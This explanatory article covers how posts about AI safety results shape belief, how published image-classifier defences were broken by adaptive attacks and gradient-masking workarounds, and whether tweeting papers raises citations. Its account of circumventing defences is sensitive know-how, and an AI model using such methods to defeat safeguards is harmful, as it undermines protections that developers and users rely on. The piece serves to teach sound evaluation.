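# How Social Media Announcements Shape Beliefs About Progress in AI Alignment

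## How an announced safety result becomes a common belief

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend. AI safety is the wider field, which also covers misuse and accidents. A new result in either usually reaches people as an announcement, such as a thread on X (formerly Twitter), a blog post or news of a prize, often before anyone outside the team has tested the finding. Other researchers, journalists and policy staff then form a view of the result and the field's progress from a few sentences and a chart.

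Many of these announcements concern robustness, which means how well a model or safeguard keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. Robustness claims are a convenient place to watch announcements at work, because they eventually meet a fairly definite test. Somebody attacks the method, and it holds or it doesn't. (Claims about a model's values or intentions are much harder to settle.)

### The vocabulary of a robustness claim

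A defence is a method for making a model more robust. Early defences protected image classifiers, programs that label pictures, against tiny pixel changes that flip the label. Later ones protect language models against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should block. Researchers usually score language-model defences by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the defence should prevent. They usually score image-classifier defences by robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

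Neither score means much without a threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) splits these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the capability is often limited to replacing a picture x with any x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how different the two pictures are. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. The defence has to survive the worst x′ in that set, which makes robustness hard to measure. A few hundred random samples will give a decent estimate of average performance, but finding the worst case takes a search, and a search that finds nothing may only have been a poor one. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so they may find failures that random tests miss. In the paper's example, if a system fails once in a billion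 random tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

A company that sells bicycle locks might have as its threat model a thief with hand tools and five minutes, who may know how the lock works. To test a new lock, the company repeats 200 break-ins that worked on older locks. Four succeed, so the attack success rate is 2%. This is a static evaluation, because the attacks are a fixed set that nobody chose with the new lock in mind. The company then gives a locksmith the lock, its drawings and a week to break it. She finds that a sharp tap on the hinge opens it every time. This is an adaptive attack, which means that the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence. The 2% was an accurate count of the old break-ins that still worked, but it was useless to bicycle owners deciding where the lock would be safe enough to use.

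Carlini and colleagues write that a defence must pass static tests, but that an evaluation that stops there "is of very limited utility". Despite this advice, developers of language-model defences still mostly test against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic attacks that use little computing power, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

### From preprint to citation

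The usual path starts with a preprint, a paper posted on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for peer review. Conferences accommodate this practice. For example, the author handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, includes a formatting option for preprints that authors post under their own names. A team can post a preprint before anyone else has tested its results.

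One of the authors often follows with a thread. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025) tells authors that readers rarely take away more than a few sentences, and that an explanatory diagram should be eye-catching enough to be the first image in a thread. Nanda also warns against overclaiming for clicks. Still, reducing a paper to one picture and a few sentences, or sometimes to one ratio, means leaving something out, and the threat model is easily omitted.

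Researchers have professional reasons to post on social media. Jason Wei, who worked at Google and then OpenAI, decided in early 2022 that good research also requires persuading people to engage with it, and that in AI much of this happens on Twitter. In *Observations from tracking Twitter*, he describes tracking 83 of his posts between February 2022 and May 2023, recording the likes each one drew and his follower count before it and 24 hours after. Over that period he went from 378 followers to 23,600. The ten posts that gained him the most followers brought in about 8,100 of them, including 3,500 from the announcement that he was joining OpenAI. A meme about prompting got 1,200 likes but brought in only 85 followers. Wei also tried to predict how each post would do, with only slight success.

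He then gave up the exercise. Ideas for jokes and clever posts were filling his free moments, and he concluded that he had fallen for a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. He noted that the most thoughtful and informative posts are not reliably the ones that get likes. This is one person's spreadsheet, and it tracks how well an account did, not how well any paper did. Still, it is unusually candid evidence of motive, and the motive had nothing to do with deceiving anyone.

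Large accounts repost new papers within days. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied the two accounts that met their criteria for paper-sharing influencers, those of AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. These accounts shared half of their papers within 24 hours of the papers' appearance on arXiv, and 95% within a week. That is too soon for other researchers to have mounted a serious attack on a new defence. AK had also shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, so a reader who follows both will often see the same preprint twice. Some reposts are made without anyone reading the paper. According to *TweetPap* (2021), a dataset of posts about papers, nine of the ten accounts that posted the most arXiv papers on Twitter were bots.

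News coverage may add a comment from an outside expert, who has typically read the paper but not tried to break the method. Peer review, some months later, is the first formal check, and it too consists mainly of reading. In its guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether a paper is technically sound, whether evidence supports the claims, and whether the work is clear, significant and original. It doesn't ask them to rerun experiments or try to break a defence, which they would hardly have time to do. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that even a diligent reviewer gets only several weeks, at a conference that had just received more than 27,000 submissions.

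A prize makes a paper more prestigious but is not a further test of its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues recall a paper on training models privately, which won an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 at ICML, another large conference. Critics responded with statistical tests in which the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026), who has won such awards, thinks it is mostly luck whether any particular paper gets one, as he writes in *how to win a best paper award*.

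Citations follow, and they can accumulate whether or not the result is true. Researchers have cited Doc2Vec, a 2014 method, nearly 14,000 times. The paper's second author has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

People outside the team can test the result on the first day if the authors release their code or model and somebody cares enough to attack it. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. If nobody tests the result then, testing waits until another group writes an attack paper or a replication, which is slow work that the field has rewarded poorly. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announces that replication studies will have an official track at the conference for the first time in December 2026. Those papers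 must first be accepted by a separate journal, so they too will appear long after the thread that announced the result.

### What one announcement is worth

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how to reason about how much a confident announcement should change a reader's beliefs when the reader cannot test the defence.

Suppose that 20% of new defences would survive an expert attack. A low figure is reasonable because Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing defences soon turn out to be incorrect. Suppose also that a confident announcement appears with probability 0.9 if the defence is sound and 0.6 if it is not. The second figure is high because most teams behind unsound defences sincerely believe their defences work, having run static tests that went well.

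In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new defences, 200 are sound and 800 are not. Confident announcements accompany 180 of the sound defences and 480 of the unsound ones, so about 27% of the 660 confidently announced defences are sound. A reader who sees a confident announcement should therefore raise her estimate that the defence is sound only slightly, from 20% to 27%.

The same calculation can be done in odds. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 (20%) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If five accounts repost the thread and she mistakenly treats the original and the reposts as six independent signals, she multiplies by 1.5 six times instead of once, or by about 11.4 in total. Her odds become 2.85 to 1, and her belief rises to about 74%.

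If the reposters ran no tests, they would have been just as likely to share the thread if the defence were unsound, so each repost has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her estimate at 27%. A repost would deserve some weight if the reposter had tried the method or had a record of not sharing bad papers.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of research on how people learn from one another, uses the term correlation neglect for the error of treating what several people say as independent even when their sources overlap. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, produced this error in the laboratory. Subjects estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and were paid for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each generated an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages,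 each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer, so subjects could recover the original estimates with a little arithmetic. In one round the true number was 4,698, and the four estimates were 1,608, 7,240, 4,866 and 5,526, with a mean of 4,810. A subject in the second group who simply averaged the messages would answer 3,209, because A's low estimate was part of every message.

On average, subjects in the second group partly double-counted A, but most individuals either corrected for the overlap fully or hardly at all. The error nearly vanished when there were only two messages to combine, and the great majority of subjects got the problem right when they worked with both versions of it. People can evidently correct for the overlap but fail to notice that they need to, and a feed gives them little help because it seldom shows the common source. *Influence of Repetition through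 Limited Recall* (2022) offers a mathematical model of a feed reader who double-counts. Her opinions grow more extreme the more she reads, even though the number of sources is finite, and she can settle on a false belief.

Real readers are probably not as gullible as the one who reached 74%. It is true that Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found people equally confident in a conclusion whether it came from several independent sources or from one source that others repeated. But earlier experiments of this kind used only a few repetitions. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed participants up to ten mock X posts on one side of a debate about genetically modified crops. Through the first few posts, confidence rose about equally whether the posts cited different experts or the same expert again and again.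 After that it kept climbing for different experts and went flat for the single one. In the invented example, a reader who counted three posts in full and then stopped would end up at about 46%. That is well short of 74%, and still far above the 27% that the evidence supports. (The participants were members of the public judging crops. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI researchers judging defences.)

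How informative an announcement is depends on the gap between the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.6 in the example. A costly test widens that gap if an unsound defence would probably fail it, while a confident tone does little. If the team paid skilled outsiders to mount adaptive attacks, and a sound defence survives these with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 9. One such report then raises the reader's confidence that the defence is sound from 20% to about 69%, without any reposts. Nanda gives authors much the same rule, that a good experiment has results that differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

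Released code helps in two ways. A team with private doubts has some reason to withhold its code, so releasing it is some evidence of confidence. Once the code is out, months without a successful attack also become some evidence for the claim, at least if capable people have been trying. Stated failure conditions help because an attacker can then see what would refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues observe that without a threat model, a defence proposal is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

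Tests, like posts, provide more evidence when they are independent of each other. Five laboratories that replay the same fixed list of attacks have mostly repeated one test.

### Attention, belief and the state of the field

A post can change three things, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The first is attention, meaning who opens the paper, discusses it and later cites it. Most of the measurements concern attention. Weissburg and colleagues, for instance, found more citations for papers that the two large accounts had shared than for similar papers they had not. But a citation count cannot show whether anyone came to believe the result, because people also cite defences they are trying to break.

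The worked example is about belief in one result. A later test can correct that belief if people hear about the test, but often they don't. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a published critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. They also describe a researcher who found that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned rival. He reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it.

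Belief about the field's progress is the hardest of the three to correct, because no single experiment can test it. In the example, there are 660 confident announcements, but only 180 of the defences are sound. Someone who sees and believes them all will think the field has more than three times as many working defences as it has, even if every author was sincere. Something similar has happened in deep reinforcement learning, a neighbouring area that trains systems by trial and error. In 2021 a group of researchers re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications there and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had reported. Some of the papers were six years old by then. Schaeffer and colleagues call the field's mistaken belief an "illusion of progress".

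Readers can also confuse two kinds of result that may appear in the same feed under the name of alignment. An effective jailbreak defence makes a model harder to misuse, which is valuable, but it may have no bearing on whether the model pursues goals its developers never intended.

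## 2017 to 2020: image-classifier defences that passed peer review and then failed

Robustness claims about image classifiers were the field's first long series of confident claims that later failed. Between 2017 and 2020, three teams re-tested more than two dozen defences, most of them accepted at leading conferences, and found that nearly all were much weaker than reported.

### Adversarial examples and the worst case

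An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. For example, a classifier might label an altered picture of a cat as a truck, even though a person still sees a cat. The usual limit on the change to any colour value is ε = 8/255, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The attacker normally has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the classifier, its weights and its defence.

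Let x be the picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and δ the attacker's change. The loss ℓ is a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The worst case within the bound is then

max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. Unless a defence comes with a mathematical proof, the robust accuracy that testers report is only an upper limit, which a better search can lower but never raise.

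The search usually follows the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each colour value increases. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss most, trims any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats this many times.

A simplified example with invented weights shows why the gradient matters so much. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images, has 3,072 colour values. Suppose each value pushes the classifier's score up or down with a weight of 0.05. Changing every value by 0.031 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.09, because the effects mostly cancel out. If the attacker uses the gradient to choose each direction, the effects add up and the score moves by about 4.8, which is 55 times as far, even though the changes are no easier to see.

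### Gradient masking

A defence can therefore look strong just because it deprives the attacker of a useful gradient, which is called gradient masking. The misclassified pictures still exist within ε of the original, but the usual search no longer finds them. Similarly, if a smooth hillside were cut into steps, the top would be just as high, but someone feeling for the slope underfoot would find level ground on every step.

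Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient carries no information. The defence's developers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not run on such a code, so they designed one that would, and their best model kept 80% accuracy against it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reproduced the 80%, then computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 30%.

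"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" uses the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, whether or not the designer intended it. The paper describes three causes. Some defences used operations with no usable slope. Others made random changes to the picture or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. A third group passed the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large.

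Masking leaves signs that readers can check for. An attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well as one who knows less, and an attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. An attack with no limit on distortion can replace the whole picture, so if it still fails on some pictures, something is wrong with the attack. The thermometer paper reported one of these signs. Pictures made to fool a different model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%.

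### Combined defences in 2017, accepted ones in 2018

One response to a weak defence is to combine several, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues, including Carlini, tested this approach. One of their targets, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on a picture and on coarser copies of it, and flags the picture if the outputs differ too much. Its developers had reported that it could tell altered pictures from untouched ones with 99.74% accuracy when the attacker was unaware of the detector. He and colleagues used an attack adapted to the detector, and for every picture they tried, they produced an altered version that evaded detection. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had a lower average suspicion score than the originals (0.168 against 0.225).

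They also joined three detectors that different groups had developed separately. To fool all three at once, an attacker needed 60% more distortion than for an undefended classifier, which was still too little for a person to see. The detectors shared many of their blind spots. Pictures made to fool either of the two stronger detectors also fooled the weakest more than 90% of the time. (The hope of combining weak defences returned with an ensemble defence in 2024.)

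Most of the defences in that study were preprints or workshop papers, so review at a main conference might still filter out the bad ones. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues tested defences that had passed such review. They counted 13 defence papers accepted by ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof.

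Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks broke six of those completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partly, reducing it to 55%. One of the six was a detection method not intended as a defence. The two that held up were adversarial training, discussed below, and a variant with a much lower claimed accuracy of 16% at about half the usual ε. Athalye and colleagues attribute that lower claim to proper testing with a strong attack. An earlier version of their paper covers only eight defences, which is why some accounts give the result as seven of eight.

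ICLR was due to tell authors its decisions on 29 January 2018, and the attack paper was online in February. The conference did not open until 30 April, so several teams went to Vancouver to present defences that others had already broken.

In June the attack paper won one of two best paper awards at ICML, out of more than 600 accepted papers, according to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). Refutations rarely receive that much recognition. This one also explained why the defences had seemed to work and listed warning signs for later authors to check.

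### Thirteen more defences in 2020

Authors began to adopt the obvious remedy, which was to attack their own defences adaptively before publishing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether the newer defences were therefore sound.

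Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Ten of the papers had included an explicit adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences using only techniques that other researchers had already published. They sent their findings to every defence team before publication, and the twelve teams that replied all confirmed that the attacks worked.

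The table gives robust accuracy for some of the defences from both studies. The datasets and bounds differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Before re-test | After re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the picture first) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
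| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only each layer's strongest signals) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes (many classifiers vote) | 57% | 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity (several deliberately different models) | 48% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (blends the picture with others), with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |

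Some defences looked strong in their original tests because the attacks used to test them stopped too early. The ensemble diversity paper ran several attacks, but they were all similar, and each took ten steps of size ε/10. Such an attack can only just reach the edge of the permitted region, and only if every step goes in the same direction. Simple changes to the attack were enough to remove most of the defence's accuracy. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps brought it to 10%, and making three attempts per picture brought it to 7%. A newer attack, which did not exist when the defence was published, brought it to zero.

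Other teams reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, which made it more like a static test. Some teams aimed their attacks at the wrong target. For example, one defence used a separate detector for each label, and the team's attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, though only the detector for the predicted label mattered. Targeting one label at a time cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

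A few results should have looked impossible. For example, the error-correcting codes paper, one of the three without an adaptive test, reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label better than by guessing.

None of this requires bad faith. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists. The same person usually does both the attacking and the defending, and when her attack on her own method fails, she has the result she was hoping for, so it is natural to stop there.

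Tramèr and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences added no robustness, but they don't say that the underlying ideas are worthless. One defence, which deletes pixels and reconstructs them, kept 15% accuracy under their best attack, and they judged the model somewhat robust.

### A starting estimate for the reader

This history gives readers a rough base rate for how often claims about new defences hold up. Two of the nine ICLR defences kept their claims, or 22%, close to the invented 20% in the earlier worked example. Adding the thirteen from 2020 lowers the rate to two of 22, or 9%. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from that example, a confident announcement would raise a reader's estimate that a new claim will hold from 9% to only 13%.

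The 9% survival rate is probably a little too low. Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and a drop from 57% to 43.9% counts as a failure just as a drop from 50% to almost nothing does. But both survivors were forms of adversarial training, and none of the other twenty held up as reported. Readers should start by giving low odds of holding up to a heuristic defence (one without a proof) that relies on a new trick and has been attacked only by its authors.

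Reviewers had accepted all 22 papers, so these success rates already account for peer review. A reader who starts from them has no reason to raise her estimate when a thread mentions that a conference accepted the paper. Acceptance may still be worth something, since rejected defences could well have done worse, but it was no substitute for testing the defences with attacks. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem when they re-tested language-model defences in 2025.

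### Adversarial training, and where image robustness stands

Adversarial training is the main exception. The idea dates from 2013, and the version that held up is that of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, one of the nine ICLR papers. It trains the classifier on its own worst cases, choosing the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ].

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier. In each round of training, an attack searches for the most damaging change to each picture, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. This does not interfere with the gradient. Madry and colleagues' own evaluation had also checked for every warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list.

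In the 2018 tests, the method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks released in 2020. That is a drop of about three points, whereas other defences from the same conference lost nearly all their accuracy.

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used in it, which explains some of the odder results above. The thermometer model had trained against a weak attack, and at 30% it was less robust than plain adversarial training. Adding k-Winners-Take-All to an adversarially trained model also made it easier to break. When an announcement says a new method was "combined with adversarial training", readers need to know how it compares with adversarial training alone.

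Defences have improved slowly since then. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. It too was adversarially trained, partly on 300 million synthetic images. An ordinary model gets 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack. An attacker can still make the best model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right.

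Even this leaderboard needs people to keep attacking its entries. The second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, until a stronger attack brought it down to 73.10%. A NeurIPS 2021 defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% in the same way. In 2021 Yao, Bielik and colleagues tested 24 defences with a program that assembled attacks to suit each one, and for ten of them it did significantly better than AutoAttack (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*). Scores from a standard test are useful for comparing models, but they give only an upper limit on the models' robustness.

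These figures also cover a narrow threat model. Training against small changes to every colour value gives only limited protection against other kinds of change. In a talk on their paper, Athalye and colleagues defined adversarial examples as any inputs crafted to fool a network. They said this definition is hard to formalise, while the version that limits the size of the change to ε is easy to formalise but incomplete.

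Classifiers remain harder to defend on larger and more varied pictures, even when attacks stay within the bound. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for public models on ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. Eleven of these models, not including the strongest, scored between 38.8% and 53.6%, even though the attacker was limited to changes half as large as those allowed on CIFAR-10.

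## 2018 to 2026: measured effects of posts on citations, attention and belief

Most research on how posts affect papers measures citations, which are public and easy to count. Researchers who compared posted papers with similar unposted ones mostly found sizeable gains, while those who chose at random which papers to post mostly found small gains or none. Much of this disagreement probably comes from selection, since people post about papers they already expect to matter.

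### Comparing posted papers with unposted ones

Weissburg and colleagues conducted the study closest to AI safety. They collected the papers that AK and Aran Komatsuzaki shared between December 2018 and October 2023, and paired each with a control paper matched on nine covariates, or background variables. Both papers in a pair had the same year, venue and open-access status. They also fell in the same bands for number of authors, and for the citations and h-index of both the first author and the most prominent one. (An author with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) An algorithm then chose the pairs closest in topic, based on their titles and abstracts.

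The procedure found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared. AK's had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their controls, and Komatsuzaki's had 31, compared with 12. The abstract's description of the medians as "2-3 times higher" is a slight overstatement, since the ratios are 1.7 and 2.6.

*Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X* (Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz, 2024) is a much larger study of half a million papers, though most are in physics and only 18,113 are in computer science. It estimates effects for papers published up to 2017, so that each had five years to collect citations. Computer science conference papers that appeared early on arXiv gained an estimated 21.1 ± 17.4 citations over those years. Papers promoted on X gained an estimated 44.4 ± 8, in a sample where the average paper had about 70. In physics, promotion on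 X added an estimated 6.9 ± 3.5. Bagchi and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that word of mouth matters more in computer science. The effect of a post in that field also grew over the first four years.

Their method, doubly robust estimation, uses two models. One predicts a paper's citations from variables such as the authors' records, the conference, the subfield and the date. The other uses the same variables to predict whether anyone posted about the paper. The estimate is correct if either model is correct and the variables include everything that affects both posting and citations. These variables include little information about a paper's quality beyond which conference accepted it.

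The estimate for X also rests on few comparable papers, so its true uncertainty is probably much larger than ± 8. The comparison needs papers that could have ended up in either group, but the second model separated posted papers from unposted ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is expected because the listed variables include the total followers of everyone who posted about the paper, which is zero for every unposted paper. The arXiv estimate is less affected, with a score of 0.77, but its range runs from about 4 extra citations to about 39.

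Larger samples don't remove selection bias. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) covers 17.6 million papers and reports a clear positive association between Twitter attention and impact, even after excluding posts by people promoting their own work. The sample is large enough to rule out chance, but the association could still be entirely due to people posting about better papers.

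Activity on GitHub, where researchers share code, may be a better early guide than Twitter to which AI papers will be cited. In *GitScholar*, Guandalino, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that GitHub activity gave a stronger and cleaner signal than a public snapshot of Twitter data. Adding GitHub activity to author and citation data improved the precision of early predictions of which papers would be among the most cited by up to 12 percentage points.

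### Why matching cannot remove selection on quality

Let Y₁ be the citations a paper would collect if an influencer shared it, and Y₀ the citations it would collect otherwise. Among papers that match on all nine covariates,

average citations of shared papers − average citations of unshared papers
= average of (Y₁ − Y₀) for shared papers
+ [average Y₀ of shared papers − average Y₀ of unshared papers].

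The first term on the right is the effect of sharing. The bracket is the citation advantage that shared papers would have had anyway, and it is zero only if influencers choose among matched papers in a way unrelated to future citations. Matching removes only the part of this advantage that the nine covariates capture.

Selection on qualities that the covariates miss can produce a large gap in citations. Suppose 1,000 hypothetical papers have identical covariates, but 200 contain a striking idea. Those 200 will get 30 citations each and the other 800 will get 10 each, whether or not they are shared. An influencer reads the abstracts and shares half of the striking papers and a tenth of the others. The 180 shared papers then average 21.1 citations and the 820 unshared ones average 12.4. The ratio is 1.7, the same as for AK's medians.

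Differences of this size do exist among papers that look alike on paper. At the 2023 ICML conference, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors with several submissions to rank their own work before the reviews came in. Among authors with more than one accepted paper, the papers they ranked first averaged 27.4 citations over the following 16 months and the papers they ranked last averaged 13.8. So two papers with an author, a conference and a year in common can differ by a factor of two in a way that at least one person could see in advance. (Authors may also promote their favourites harder, in which case part of the factor of two is itself an effect of promotion.)

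Weissburg and colleagues tried to address this problem by comparing review scores within pairs. They found no significant difference and concluded that they had controlled for quality. But scores were available for only 939 of the 7,222 unique pairs, and review scores are a poor measure of whatever drives citations. In the ICML data, an author's higher-scored accepted papers did not get significantly more citations than the lower-scored ones. The most cited paper, with 979 citations, had a lower score than its authors' other submissions.

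Their second method relied on review scores, which a post should not change. Any difference in scores between shared and unshared papers must therefore come from selection, so they subtracted it from the difference in citations. Before this correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected estimates were smaller but all still positive. The correction works only if the hidden advantages of shared papers raise review scores as much as they raise citations. Weissburg and colleagues list hype among those advantages, and hype seems unlikely to affect reviewers and citing authors equally.

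If selection does explain much of the gap, the two influencers are good at spotting papers that other people will cite. Their choice to share a paper is then some evidence that it is interesting, but not that its claims will hold up when tested. Reviewers, who did look for errors, scored the shared papers no higher than the others.

### Randomised trials

Researchers can eliminate the head start by choosing at random which papers to post. Journals and scientists have run several such trials, all in medicine and the life sciences.

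The trial with the largest reported effect was in heart and lung surgery. Luc, Archer and colleagues (2020), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, randomly divided 112 articles into two equal groups. One surgeon tweeted four articles a day from one group for two weeks, and eleven colleagues were to retweet each one. Their combined following was 52,893, according to the protocol. They reported that after a year the tweeted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

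Nicholas Christakis (2020), a sociologist and physician with a large following, posted on Twitter that the tweeted papers in the trial had four times more citations a year later, and that the surgeons had about 58,000 followers. Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research, counts 10,035 X users who have shared the trial.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, questioned the result in *Intention to Tweet* (2020). He noted that the report did not name the source of its citation counts, and that he could find only 23 of the 56 tweeted articles in the surgeons' feeds. (The surgeons later released links to all 56.) He then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier paper. *Reanalysis of Tweeting Study Yields No Citation Benefit* (2020) reports that about 2.4 years after publication, the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the rest 4.9, a difference that chance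 could easily explain. The list also contained 16 editorials and 3 reviews, which the trial's stated methods excluded.

The surgeons stood by their data in a reply that Davis quotes in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* (2020). They called the raw data their intellectual property and said nobody could reconstruct the citation counts for the exact dates they had used. The second point is a weak defense because citations accumulate. An average lead of 2.4 citations should not shrink to 0.6 unless the untweeted articles later caught up, and Davis saw no lead in any year he plotted. Until someone can examine the original data, the reported gain deserves little weight.

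The most careful trial is *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024). Eleven life scientists, who averaged about 15,000 followers at the start, each took one journal. Every month a coordinator picked five recent articles from each journal at random. The scientist tweeted the first in their usual style and did not post about the other four. After ten rounds, there were 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. None of the scientists told their followers about the experiment.

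In the five journals that supplied data, the tweets increased downloads to 3.9 times those of control articles on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times on the next day. Three years later, other people had also posted more about the tweeted articles, with 24.0 tweets per article compared with 11.7 for controls. The tweeted articles had slightly more citations, 8.6 compared with 8.0 on Web of Science and 13.4 compared with 12.0 on Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

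Branch and colleagues conclude that highly tweeted papers get more citations because they are more valuable ("good papers are good"). *Social media posts about research 'fail to boost citations'* (Times Higher Education, 2024) brought this explanation to a wider audience, but the trial does not establish it. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to detect a 12% gain in Google Scholar citations and 770 to detect a 7% gain in Web of Science citations. The reported p-value is consistent with anything from about 10% fewer Google Scholar citations to about a third more, which rules out a doubling from a post of this kind but not a modest gain.

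The results of the other trials seem similar. Branch and colleagues review three of them, in public health, cardiology and headache research. In *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) followed neurosurgery articles for four and a half years after a single post from the journal's account. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* describes a similar trial with a one-year follow-up.

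| Trial | Articles | Promotion | Citations, promoted against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 (not significant) |
| Luc and colleagues | 112 | One tweet and up to eleven retweets | 3.1 against 0.7 as reported; 5.5 against 4.9 in the later reanalysis |
| Cardiology | 694 | Twitter, with a day of free access | 12% more (not significant after a statistical correction) |
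| Headache research | 48 | Press releases, graphics and many platforms | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
| Branch and colleagues | 550 | One tweet by a well-followed scientist | 7% to 12% more (not significant) |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 177 | One post by the journal | 12.8 against 16.5 (not significant) |
| *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* | 162 | Posts on Twitter/X | Median of 1 in both groups |

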